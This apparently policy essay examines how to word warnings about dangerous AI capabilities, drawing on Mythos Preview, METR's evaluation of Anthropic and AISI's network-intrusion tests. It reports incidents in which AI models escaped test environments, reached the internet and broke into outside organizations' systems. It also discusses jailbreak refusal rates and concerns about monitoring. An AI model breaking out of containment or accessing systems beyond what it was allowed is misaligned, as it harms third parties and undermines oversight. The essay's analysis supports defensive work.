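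The labels are a convention and don't technically prevent forwarding, so a sender should expect a GREEN message with thousands of readers to reach an attacker eventually. A label that is too strict also does harm. Many of the German site owners passed the message they received to a colleague or contractor, and a label that limits a warning to a company's own staff may keep it from the outside technician who maintains the server.

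### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that it did not plan to make generally available. It had judged that the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had used the model over the preceding weeks to find thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

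How much Anthropic disclosed about a flaw depended on whether a fix existed. It described three cases that developers had already patched. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The third was a chain of flaws in Linux that let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. For many other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash of the details and promised to release them once a fix was in place.

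A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a document. Recovering the document from the string is impractical, but anyone who later sees the document can repeat the calculation and check that the strings match. When Anthropic publishes the details of a flaw, readers can confirm that it had written them down by April 7. Until then, the hash gives them no evidence that the flaw is real or serious.

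Anthropic also withheld the model itself from the public but described it at length. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* mentions a 244-page model card, the first that Anthropic had published for a model it was not selling commercially. Eleven outside partners got early access, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. So did more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, which the announcement did not name. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

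#### The case for early access

The approach gives defenders time. In The Record's *UK warns businesses to address cyber risks amid Anthropic AI panic*, Oxford professor Ciaran Martin compared this period to football's transfer window and urged organizations to upgrade their defenses while it lasted. The partners also make software that many other people use, so a dental practice that has never heard of Project Glasswing is safer once Microsoft has fixed a flaw in Windows, provided it installs the update.

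Organizations already struggle to install the patches they have, and a project that finds thousands of new flaws leads to many more. Early access speeds up writing fixes but not installing them. The project probably helps most when partners run the software they repair, as cloud services do, because they can then close a flaw for every customer at once.

It is also unknown how long the time advantage will last. Anthropic expected such capabilities to spread before long, and The Record's publisher had reported on leaked Chinese documents describing efforts to build AI systems that move through defended networks undetected. An ordinary software flaw is kept secret until the software's maker releases a fix, but an AI capability has no equivalent date because one company's safeguards do not stop another developer from training a similar model.

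#### Was the danger overstated?

According to The Record, some researchers, including the security technologist Bruce Schneier, thought the early claims risked exaggerating the immediate threat. It notes that people had issued similar warnings about earlier AI tools. These researchers still thought the steady spread of hacking tools was a reason for organizations to reassess their defenses. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in its model seeming powerful, since it planned to charge participants once their credits ran out.

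The UK's AI Security Institute supported part of each view. It rated Mythos Preview the most capable hacking model it had assessed, but stressed that its test networks were easier to break into than real ones. The three patched flaws are good evidence that the model could find bugs that people had missed for decades, but three examples cannot confirm a claim about thousands. The hashes allow a better test. If most turn out to match serious flaws that developers then patched, the April announcement was accurate, and if few do, Schneier's caution was right. Either result should affect how far people trust Anthropic's next warning.

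#### Who was left out

The named partners were all American organizations, and most were very large. Anthropic did not explain in the announcement how it had chosen them or the other 40. Aspen Digital, the technology program of the Aspen Institute think tank, criticizes "ad hoc or preferential releases" of models with advanced hacking abilities and calls for a public framework, beginning with who is eligible. Such a framework would not require publishing technical secrets, just as companies already publish their vulnerability disclosure policies without publishing the vulnerabilities.

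The complaint is strongest for organizations that write their own software. A bank outside the project benefits when Apple or Microsoft fixes a product, but nobody in the project is examining the bank's own payment system. A reasonable reply is that each additional organization with access is another place where the model could leak or an employee could misuse it. That is a reason to limit how many organizations have access, but not to leave the selection rules unpublished.

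On October 6, Anthropic moved to three access tiers that security teams can apply for, and placed existing Glasswing members in the one called Specialized Access. Applications improve on invitations because a company Anthropic has never heard of can ask for access.

### A reporting system for AI capabilities

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, June 2024) adapts the disclosure process for software vulnerabilities to AI capabilities that could help attackers or defenders. The proposal draws on interviews with 66 experts and has three roles. Finders, such as developers and outside testers, discover a dangerous capability. A coordinator, preferably inside the US government, receives reports, sorts them by importance and helps decide who learns of the capability first. Defenders, such as agencies, AI companies and DNA synthesis firms, take countermeasures.

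Their worked example resembles the events of April 2026. Midway through training, a developer learns that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, who passes the report to CISA. CISA repeats the evaluation and alerts the National Security Council, while the developer tightens security around the model. Agencies and the developer then use the model to find and patch flaws. A year later, a hostile country develops a similar model but achieves very little with it.

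O'Brien and colleagues argue that this works only if, until countermeasures are ready, attackers either don't know the capability exists or can't get a model that has it. Anthropic gave up the first condition by announcing Mythos Preview and relied entirely on the second. The announcement did let organizations outside the project know they had a reason to hurry, but they learned little about what to do.

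Many of the experts also said, without prompting, that definitions of dangerous capabilities are too vague. A company that cannot tell what it has to report may report everything to avoid liability, which overwhelms the coordinator, or report nothing because it is unsure whether it is legally protected. Vague warnings create the same difficulty for recipients later in the process.

Parts of the proposal now exist in some form. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic and other companies use a dangerous capability for defense, as O'Brien and colleagues recommended, but Anthropic organized the project and chose the participants. The company also reported ongoing discussions with US officials. In Britain, a minister told MPs on December 3 that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). But these tests depend on consent. Ruberry (2026)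 reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

The proposal by O'Brien and colleagues built on a 2023 executive order that made developers report certain test results to the federal government, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Later that year, California passed SB 53, which requires large developers to report serious safety incidents to the state and to send it summaries of some risk assessments. Incident reports usually come after something has gone wrong, whereas O'Brien and colleagues wanted defenders to hear beforehand.

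The central coordinator still seems to be missing. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a shorter version of the proposal, describes a related gap, the lack of clear responsibility for responding to each kind of threat. Cybersecurity has CISA and established channels for sharing information, but an article in War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine, found no ready mechanism for government and industry to share information about biological risks from AI. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, has since proposed that developers report early signs of a dangerous capability as soon as they find them, before the model is fully capable or on sale. That would give more warning, but someone would still have to receive the reports.

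### Vouching for evidence the public cannot see

Sometimes no version of the evidence is safe to publish, or a company refuses to publish it. A trusted outsider can then examine the evidence and report a conclusion. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it works with evaluators because some safety information could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive.

The most detailed example comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates advanced AI models. It studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which matters because faster progress leaves everyone else less time to prepare. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data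 on benchmarks, computing power and staffing.

On November 5, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. The public can check part of this estimate against a combined set of benchmarks, on which scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, although other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

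METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. Readers cannot check that evidence, but the report lists the kinds that the evaluators saw and could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of likely bottlenecks. Under the agreement between the two organizations, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted information.

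#### What METR could establish

METR had access to both Anthropic's public report and the private version, so it could notice a difference that readers of only the public report could not. In August, Anthropic publicly stated that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

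METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public, which makes its reassurances worth more. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a staff survey with too few respondents. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

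#### What METR could not establish

Readers still depend on METR's judgment. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own team was not unanimous. Readers therefore have to trust METR to weigh the evidence well, which takes much more trust than relying on it to report one decisive measurement honestly. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, had argued in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that outsiders cannot tell good evaluators from overly friendly ones if they see only a verdict.

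An evaluator also cannot vouch for what it was not shown. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which reviewed an earlier report, did not assess whether Anthropic had been right to leave out the non-public evidence.

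The evaluator's independence also matters. METR took no payment for the assessment, but it acknowledges that several AI companies, including Anthropic, have given it free use of their models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that it could lose access in future if it criticized redactions. Disclosing these problems lets readers allow for them, and the critical reviews suggest that they have not made METR timid. A less principled evaluator could have the same problems and not disclose them.

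Some recipients need to see the evidence behind a warning. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a theoretical paper about two competing laboratories, concludes that a laboratory will doubt a rival's warning unless it can come close to verifying the evidence for itself. This is a problem for warnings about the speed of AI research, because the evidence that would persuade a competitor to slow down may also show it how to go faster.

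Members of parliament are not competitors, though, and could read the evidence in confidence. The House of Commons business committee asked Anthropic for the full report on November 27. In a letter of December 4, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf, accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this "a trade-off". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026). He argued that a reason not to publish something is no reason to keep it from a committee, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. Byrne has the better argument, because commercial sensitivity justifies limiting who can read the full report, but not withholding it from the committee unless Anthropic believes that the committee would leak it. Zvi Mowshowitz,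 a writer on AI, gave Anthropic credit for the access it had allowed METR and suggested that the US Congress demand the full report too (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

### What belongs in each version

A sender can start with a public version that includes everything recipients need to act, then move a detail to a private version only if it would help an attacker or competitor more than it helps those recipients. If the sender withholds evidence, they should state in the public version what kind of evidence is missing, why, and who has checked it. The private version should also have a date when its secrecy ends unless somebody justifies extending it.

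| | Public version | Sector-only version | Private version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Anyone who may be at risk | Security teams in the affected industry, and their regulator | The software's maker, a government coordinator, an outside evaluator |
| Sharing label | CLEAR | GREEN or AMBER | AMBER+STRICT or RED |
| Who is at risk | Products, versions and settings, once there is a fix or workaround | Also products still awaiting a fix, if users can protect them | Also the names of organizations known to be exposed |
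| The danger | What an attacker could gain, in a sentence | Traces that an intruder leaves | The technical account needed to reproduce the problem |
| Likelihood | A range and a period | Also the number and type of attacks seen | The data and method behind the estimate |
| What to do, by when | A few steps and a date | Also temporary measures for systems that cannot be updated yet | A date for the fix and a date for publication |
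| How to check | A quick test that any administrator can run | A search of the logs for the traces | A test that shows whether the fix works |
| Evidence held back | Its kind, the reason, and who has checked it | Also a contact who can share more | As little as possible, with a reason for each gap |

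## Wording a warning about a dangerous AI capability

A dangerous capability is something an AI model can do that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks unaided. Warning people about one is harder than warning them about Farlink, because they have no version number to look up and no patch to install. A model that can break into networks makes many existing weaknesses easier to attack, so the sender has to choose which weaknesses to write about, and in whose systems.

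### Three warnings from 2026

On April 15, eight days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, two British ministers published *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), a letter to business leaders that based its warning on AISI's tests of the model. On August 27, more than 100 organizations, including Anthropic, Google and Cisco, signed OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which begins "We have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses." On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described how two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network in every completed run. AISI wrote it as a test report, but British officials cited it as grounds for action the same day.

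| | Ministers' letter, April 15 | Open letter, August 27 | AISI report, December 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is at risk | Businesses of every size, in every sector | Every organization, with hospitals and water plants as examples | Nobody in particular, since the target was a made-up company |
| From what | AI that finds software flaws and writes attack code | More widespread and sophisticated AI-enabled attacks | Two named models that broke into a well-defended test network |
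| How likely | No estimate | No estimate | 23 successes in 23 completed runs, but no estimate for real networks |
| By when | The next board meeting, for one step | "In the coming months" | No date |
| What to do | Three steps | Ten instructions for every organization, plus lists for three other groups | No advice |
| How to tell it is done | A certificate for one step, a registration for another | "Verify results", without a method | Does not apply |

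The ministers' letter is the most useful of the three to an ordinary company. Its three steps are to discuss cyber risk at board level, get the Cyber Essentials certificate, and follow NCSC advice and join Early Warning. Kendall and Jarvis also tell small firms which toolkit to use and large firms which framework to use, and they say getting certified is "neither expensive nor difficult" for most businesses. They acknowledge that companies should take the same steps against ordinary attacks, so readers don't have to look for a special defense against AI.

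The first step combines several tasks, including adopting a code of practice, rehearsing a serious incident and considering insurance. The letter gives AISI's estimate that the capabilities of leading models are doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before, but it doesn't specify what is doubling, so a manager can't use the figure to estimate the chance of a break-in. In October, ministers had already asked FTSE 350 companies to use the same code and join the same service. AISI's new result was a good reason to write again, but a company that had ignored the October letter would have found no new consequence for ignoring this one.

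The August letter sensibly divides the work among organizations in general, security companies, governments and AI developers. Its signatories ask governments to pay for essential services that lack staff or money, and they suggest a fallback for systems that nobody can patch without disrupting a service. But the paragraph addressed to every organization contains ten instructions in six sentences. One is to fix "the highest-risk weaknesses", but each reader has to work out what those are. Another is to put security ahead of everything except critical operations, with no end date, which few organizations can keep up for long. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* points out that the signatories also made no commitments and set no deadlines for themselves.

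AISI's report is the most exact about what happened. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the institute spent five months building a test network called Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike earlier test networks, it had no weak route for models to find. GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all 12 runs, taking a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, taking a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

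AISI was equally exact about the limits of its test, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out. It tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, on a network that was smaller than most corporate ones and had no security team watching it. A setup error also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended, though no passwords, so in effect they began as an attacker who already had a foothold. AISI still calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because a test shows only what the models managed in that one environment.

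Some of these qualifications were lost in news coverage. Headlines reported the fastest run, which took five hours, a third of the median time. Thesis9 notes that some coverage claimed the model did in five hours what took humans five months, although the humans spent those months building the network, not attacking it. A sender can make such mistakes less likely by opening with the median time and stating the test conditions in the same sentence.

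NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published the same day, supplied some of the missing details. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the agency thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those without Cyber Essentials. It asked technical teams to take whatever they could off the internet, retire systems they could no longer patch or monitor, and then strengthen the rest with measures such as passkeys and tested backups.

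This is much closer to a usable warning, and its order of priorities helps, but two phrases would still cause trouble. "A proportion" could mean 2% or 60%. The NCSC also wants internet-facing systems patched "within hours (rather than days)", but Verizon's median time for a full fix was 43 days. A team that cannot patch nearly that fast gets more from the advice to disconnect systems, which it can follow this week.

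### The case for general warnings

People who write general warnings can fairly reply that they are doing a different job. A letter like August's puts a danger in front of those who can write rules and spend public money, and they supply the details later. The 9/11 Commission valued broad estimates for a similar reason. The months after the Mythos announcement are a good test of this argument, because they ended in legal duties:

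- **April 7:** Anthropic announces Mythos Preview.
- **May 22:** Politico publishes a leaked draft of a US executive order on AI and security. Around the same time, President Trump postpones the signing.
- **June 2:** Trump signs the order.
- **June 10:** CISA issues its directive on patching deadlines.
- **December 7:** Federal civilian agencies must start meeting those deadlines.

There is decent evidence that the steps are connected. SiliconANGLE (2026) described what Anthropic's model could do as background to the White House order. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave CISA 30 days to release binding directives that would speed up the defense of civilian government systems. Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* quotes CISA describing the directive as part of its response to AI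 services that help attackers find and exploit flaws.

The connection is weaker than the dates suggest, though. Eight days is very little time to write a directive, analyze a large agency's flaws and consult other parts of government. CISA had probably started earlier, since the directive also tidied up two older ones. It would also have known what was coming, because the executive order's final text was nearly identical to the draft that leaked in May, as Pompilio (2026) notes in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*. I think the alarm over Mythos sped up the directive and gave it political cover, but was not the only reason for it.

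The order also shows how a general concern turns into action. For military networks, it asks officials only to prioritize cyber defense by "taking appropriate and expeditious action". For civilian agencies, it tells CISA what kind of document to produce and by when, and CISA delivered it three weeks early. The order's section on AI developers is voluntary. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that Trump had held the order back over worries that it might stifle innovation, and that it does not require safety tests.

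Britain received the same news in April, and its ministers responded with a letter and then a voluntary pledge that few large companies signed. General warnings therefore seem to work when they reach somebody with the power to impose a duty and the will to use it. So it makes sense to send one to a president or a regulator, but not to every organization, since most cannot issue directives. In the United States, the new duties covered only federal agencies and, through FedRAMP, their cloud suppliers. For local utilities, the order only told CISA to make tools and services easier to get.

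### What companies changed after April

Software makers changed the most. Martin reported in September that they had been issuing patches at record rates since June (*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). By November, large suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month, according to the NCSC's chief executive (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Patches are public, so these counts don't rely on software makers' claims about their own diligence. But many of these makers also had new AI tools for finding flaws, which may explain the rise better than any warning does.

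Evidence about the companies that have to install those patches is much thinner. Alger (2026), in *Only 9% of Organizations Patch Critical Vulnerabilities in 24 Hours*, describes a survey of more than 900 security practitioners in which another 74% claimed to fix serious flaws within a week. That is hard to reconcile with Verizon's 43 days, even allowing for different flaws and organizations, and people tend to overstate their own performance in such surveys. The survey, published in June, also covered a single point in time, so it could not show a change since April even if every answer were accurate.

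Attacks are an indirect sign of whether organizations did what the ministers asked for in April. On November 24 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, and that none of the weaknesses involved were new. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's explanation that AI leaves less room for error to organizations that neglect the basics. Evidently some organizations had not acted on the ministers' request, though a count of incidents doesn't show how many had.

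AISI acted on its own findings. In a two-week project, its staff used several leading models to search a test copy of their research platform for faulty settings, and fixed several real problems. AISI employs many AI testers, so it is not a typical recipient of a warning about AI capabilities, but other organizations could copy the exercise.

### Rewriting the August letter for a water utility

The August letter mentions that water treatment plants are at risk. The manager of a water district with four employees could read the paragraph addressed to all organizations and learn that she should raise her standards, replace systems, and use cheaper AI models for most of the work and the best ones for the hardest problems, but she would have no security team to do any of it.

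She could use a warning like the one below instead. The district, sender, phone number and counts are invented, but the attack on US water systems is real, and Axios reported it.

The State Drinking Water Office might send this warning to the general manager and lead operator of the Millbrook Water District on August 31, 2026: "Please check by Friday, September 4, whether strangers can reach your pump controls. If your pump or chemical controls open from the internet, a stranger who gets in could stop your pumps or change your chemical doses. Attackers recently targeted US water systems with a script that AI appears to have written, and they no longer need weeks to learn how your equipment works. In August we checked 240 systems of your size. Anyone could reach the controls at 31 of them, and strangers had tried to log in at 12 of those 31. By September 4, the lead operator should ask the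 company that installed your controls whether anyone can connect to them from outside the plant, then turn off Wi-Fi on a phone and open the address staff use for remote access. If the company says no and no login page appears, call us with the result and stop there. Otherwise, the lead operator should make sure the same day that someone at the plant can run the pumps by hand, then unplug the modem that connects the controls to the internet. By September 30, the general manager should decide whether staff need remote access. If they do, our technician will set up a safer connection at no charge. If not, leave the modem unplugged. To check that the fix worked, repeat the phone test and call 555-0142. We will test the connection from our side while you wait. These steps do not undo changes an intruder has already made, so if a setting looks wrong, switch to manual and call us at any hour. Our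 number is also on the state website, in case you doubt this letter."

The biggest change is that the warning deals with one weakness. "Fix the highest-risk weaknesses" leaves the manager to decide which ones those are. She is poorly placed to judge that, and the sender can do it once for every small utility in the state. The drawback is that the letter leaves out every other risk, such as a criminal locking up the billing records, but a second letter can cover those after the pump controls are safe.

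The warning has only two sentences about AI, because AI affects how soon she should act but not which cable to unplug. For the same reason, it leaves out the August letter's advice about which AI models to use. A person with no security staff also would not know what to ask the model, or whether to trust its answer about a live chemical pump.

The letter now comes from a state office that the district already deals with. None of the more than 100 famous companies on the impressive list of signatories will answer a call from Millbrook. The letter also addresses two people by job title and assigns each step to one of them.

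The reworded warning gives dates instead of a "limited window". Where the August letter demands incident-level urgency, the new version asks for an hour or so of work in the first week and states the point at which a district that isn't exposed can stop. Exposed districts reach the safest available state the same day and decide about money later. This turns the letter's own idea of "compensating controls", meaning substitute protection for a system that nobody can patch, into a step an operator can do with one hand.

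The warning gives the likelihood as a count because nobody has a trustworthy probability for a small water district. About 13% of the invented sample were exposed. A manager who thinks her district's chance of being exposed is anywhere near 13% has good reason to spend an hour checking.

The offer of a free technician addresses the obstacle that wording cannot remove. The August signatories asked governments to give water utilities hands-on support, but they did so in a separate paragraph that a utility manager has no reason to read. Her copy of the warning has to offer her that support and include a phone number.

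All this takes work that the signatories of the August letter did not have to do. Someone has to scan 240 utilities, hire technicians and answer the phone. A coalition of 100 companies could have paid for that in a few states and announced it in the same letter.

### Who can state what

Few senders know everything such a warning should include. An AI company knows what its model did and under which conditions, when the model will go on sale, and what its safeguards stop. OpenAI, for example, tested its models against jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model past its safeguards. It reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

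That is a large improvement, and the figure is specific enough for a reader to see its limits. At an 8.5% failure rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky. A company should therefore report how often persistent attackers succeed, as well as how often single requests do.

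A safety institute has no product to sell and can compare models from different companies on the same test. It can report which model passed, how often, at what cost and with which advantages, and it can see trends that one company cannot. According to KBY Technologies, AISI's reporting suggests that open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards, trail the best models by four to six months, and the NCSC concluded that comparable hacking ability would probably reach them during 2027. A warning can give a narrower date, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and a downloadable model of similar ability could therefore arrive between January and March 2027. A finance director can plan around "Assume that any criminal will have this by March", provided the sender adds that the lag is an estimate.

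Only a government can decide who must act and by when, and it can also decide who pays. The British division of labor nearly worked on December 1, when AISI gave results and the NCSC gave priorities, but neither could impose a deadline. A minister or regulator could have set one, for instance by giving operators of essential services until January 31 to list all their systems on the internet.

Warnings usually get vaguer when one sender writes about what another knows better. AI companies are guessing when they tell hospitals how to run their networks, and ministers who quote a doubling time without explaining it are repeating a measurement they didn't make. A joint page on which each party writes only about what it knows firsthand would be short and hard to dismiss.

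### Biological capabilities: few recipients can act

Suppose a test shows that an AI model can guide someone with basic laboratory training through making a dangerous virus. Almost nobody who reads about it in a newspaper can do anything to prevent the harm. If Witte is right, many of them will avoid thinking about the subject. Some readers may also have bad intentions, and they would learn from a detailed public warning which model to try.

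The people who can act are few, and each needs a different message:

| Recipient | What they can do | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Block such requests, restrict who has access | The exact requests that got through |
| Companies that make DNA to order | Check orders and customers more closely | Which kinds of order to look out for |
| Public health laboratories | Prepare tests and treatments | The type of disease and a rough period |
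| Government security officials | Coordinate the others, fund countermeasures | The full results and how certain they are |
| The public | Very little | That the developer found a problem, what it did, and who checked |

This division is based on reasoning, since the notification experiments all involved websites and servers. A small number of recipients is easier to contact and follow up with, though. A sender can telephone thirty DNA companies and find out within a week which have changed their screening.

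AISI tests models for chemical and biological capabilities as well as hacking, so Britain has a body that could write most of these messages. The American order of June 2 is less helpful because its system for giving the government early access to powerful models depends on a threshold for cyber capabilities. A model that was dangerous only in biology would not trigger it, so the gap in sharing biological risk information that War on the Rocks described remains.

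Developers can also commit in advance, as several have, to stricter safeguards if a model reaches a specified level of ability, called a capability threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people who have basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic was also the main party able to act on this warning, so it announced the protections along with the warning.

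A threshold helps outsiders only if they know what happens when a model crosses it. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its scale, and released the model anyway, with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people seeking fuller access. A reader might well have assumed that the top level meant no release. The rating's great advantage was that outsiders could test it. One criterion is whether the model can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal, and AISI reported that both Astra models could.

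### Loss of control: people disagree about the action

Some AI researchers worry that companies will soon use AI to automate AI research itself, and that models will then improve faster than anyone can check or control them. They mostly agree that this is dangerous but disagree about the remedy. A company that slows down alone may fall behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing view among AI developers that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no company could risk going first.

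"Pacing the Frontier", the open letter of July 28, attempts to warn despite that disagreement. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed it. Willison lists Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, among the signatories. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

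Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, which is fair. The letter names its recipient, describes the obstacle plainly and requests an action that the recipient has the power to take. It sets no date and names no particular agency, so nobody could say after a year whether the government had met the request. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter calls for neither a stop nor a pause.

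The statement probably had to be vague to get its signatures. Rivals who would never agree on when to slow down could agree that governments should have the means to do it. According to Notebookcheck, the signatories want a slowdown that others can verify instead of one that companies merely promise. Asking for the means to slow down is a sound way to handle a disputed remedy, because the tools would be useful both to people who want a pause now and to those who want one only in an emergency. Opponents of any pause may still object that a government with such tools is more likely to use them.

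The request could have been more specific without reopening the dispute. For illustration:

> By March 31, 2027, the Commerce Department should publish a method for checking, without seeing an AI company's code, whether the company has paused a training run. It should test the method on two companies that volunteer.

Readers can tell whether that has happened. It names an agency and a first product, and takes no side on when anyone should pause.

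Reports of actual incidents have already led to action. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. This prompted Anthropic to check its own tests, and it found three cases in which a Claude model had broken into another organization's systems (Crellin, *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*, 2026). OpenAI itself paused parts of its development of new models (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Neither company had to settle the argument about superhuman AI first, because OpenAI's disclosure described something that had happened, and a competitor could check for the same thing in its own records.

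By September, models from Google and Meta were also known to have reached real systems during security tests. Martin reports that in most cases, across all four companies, the models got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. A useful warning to every other developer therefore needs only a few lines. It should advise them, before the next hacking test, to remove working passwords from the test environment, cut its internet connection, confirm from inside that it is cut, and search the logs of earlier tests for outside connections. AISI kept internet access off throughout its Zero Energy tests.

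Warnings about the longer term are harder to make specific. Pachocki wrote in September that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to go on responsibly at full speed for much longer. Alignment means getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend. The statement carries weight because it comes from someone with access to OpenAI's strongest models and an interest in building more of them. But a regulator cannot tell from it how long "much longer" is or what degree would be sufficient. A company could publish which test results would make it slow down and which would let it resume full speed.

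Thresholds for AI-accelerated research are supposed to save time, but their definitions are still loose. METR thought that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, but well-informed people could disagree. If the parties have to argue over whether a threshold has been crossed, they lose that time. The warning should state how to calculate the measure, who will calculate it, and what happens while the parties disagree.

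### A checklist before issuing

An issuer can work through these questions in an afternoon with a colleague who knows the technical result and an outsider who would have to act on the warning.

1. **Who can do something about this?** If the list has thirty names, telephone them. If it has thirty thousand, write a separate version for each kind of recipient.
2. **Can a recipient find out within an hour whether it concerns them?** If not, the first step should be a check.
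3. **Do the test conditions appear next to the result?** Safeguards, starting access and the presence of defenders all change what a success means.
4. **Is there a number with a period attached?** A count of real cases will do if nobody can defend a probability.
5. **When will people without safeguards have the same ability?** Give a month, and say how you estimated it.
6. **What should each recipient do first, and who in the organization does it?** Ask two or three real recipients whether they could.
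7. **What is the date, and who will ask about it afterwards?** An issuer without authority should find one with it before publishing.
8. **If the remedy is disputed, which step would both sides accept?** Checks, logs and verification tools are good candidates.
9. **Would any detail help an attacker more than a defender?** Move it to a restricted version and say that one exists.
10. **On what day will you update or withdraw the warning?** For AI capabilities, three months is a long time.

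If the answers to the first and sixth questions are "everyone" and "be more careful", the issuer should probably publish the message as a speech or newspaper article instead of a warning.

### Measuring whether it worked

Governments that already scan for exposed systems could run an experiment with their next AI warning at little extra cost. Suppose the NCSC has a list of 3,300 organizations with an old remote-access system open to the internet. It randomly divides them into three groups of 1,100. One gets the general letter, one gets a specific version like Millbrook's, and one gets the specific version four weeks later. The NCSC scans all of them weekly and compares the share of each group that has closed the opening after four weeks.

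Groups of about 1,100 can detect a rise from 20% to 25% four times out of five. If the issuer cares only about gains of ten points or more, about 300 per group is enough. The issuer should write down beforehand which flaw it will count, on which day, and what result would persuade it to change its standard letter. If delaying a warning would be dangerous, the issuer can warn every organization at once and compare the two versions.

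For actions that a scan can't detect, the warning can ask for something the recipient can produce only by doing the work, such as a list of internet-facing systems with a named owner for each. Early Warning registrations could roughly measure the response to the ministers' April letter, as they could for the October one, though news about Mythos would account for part of any increase.

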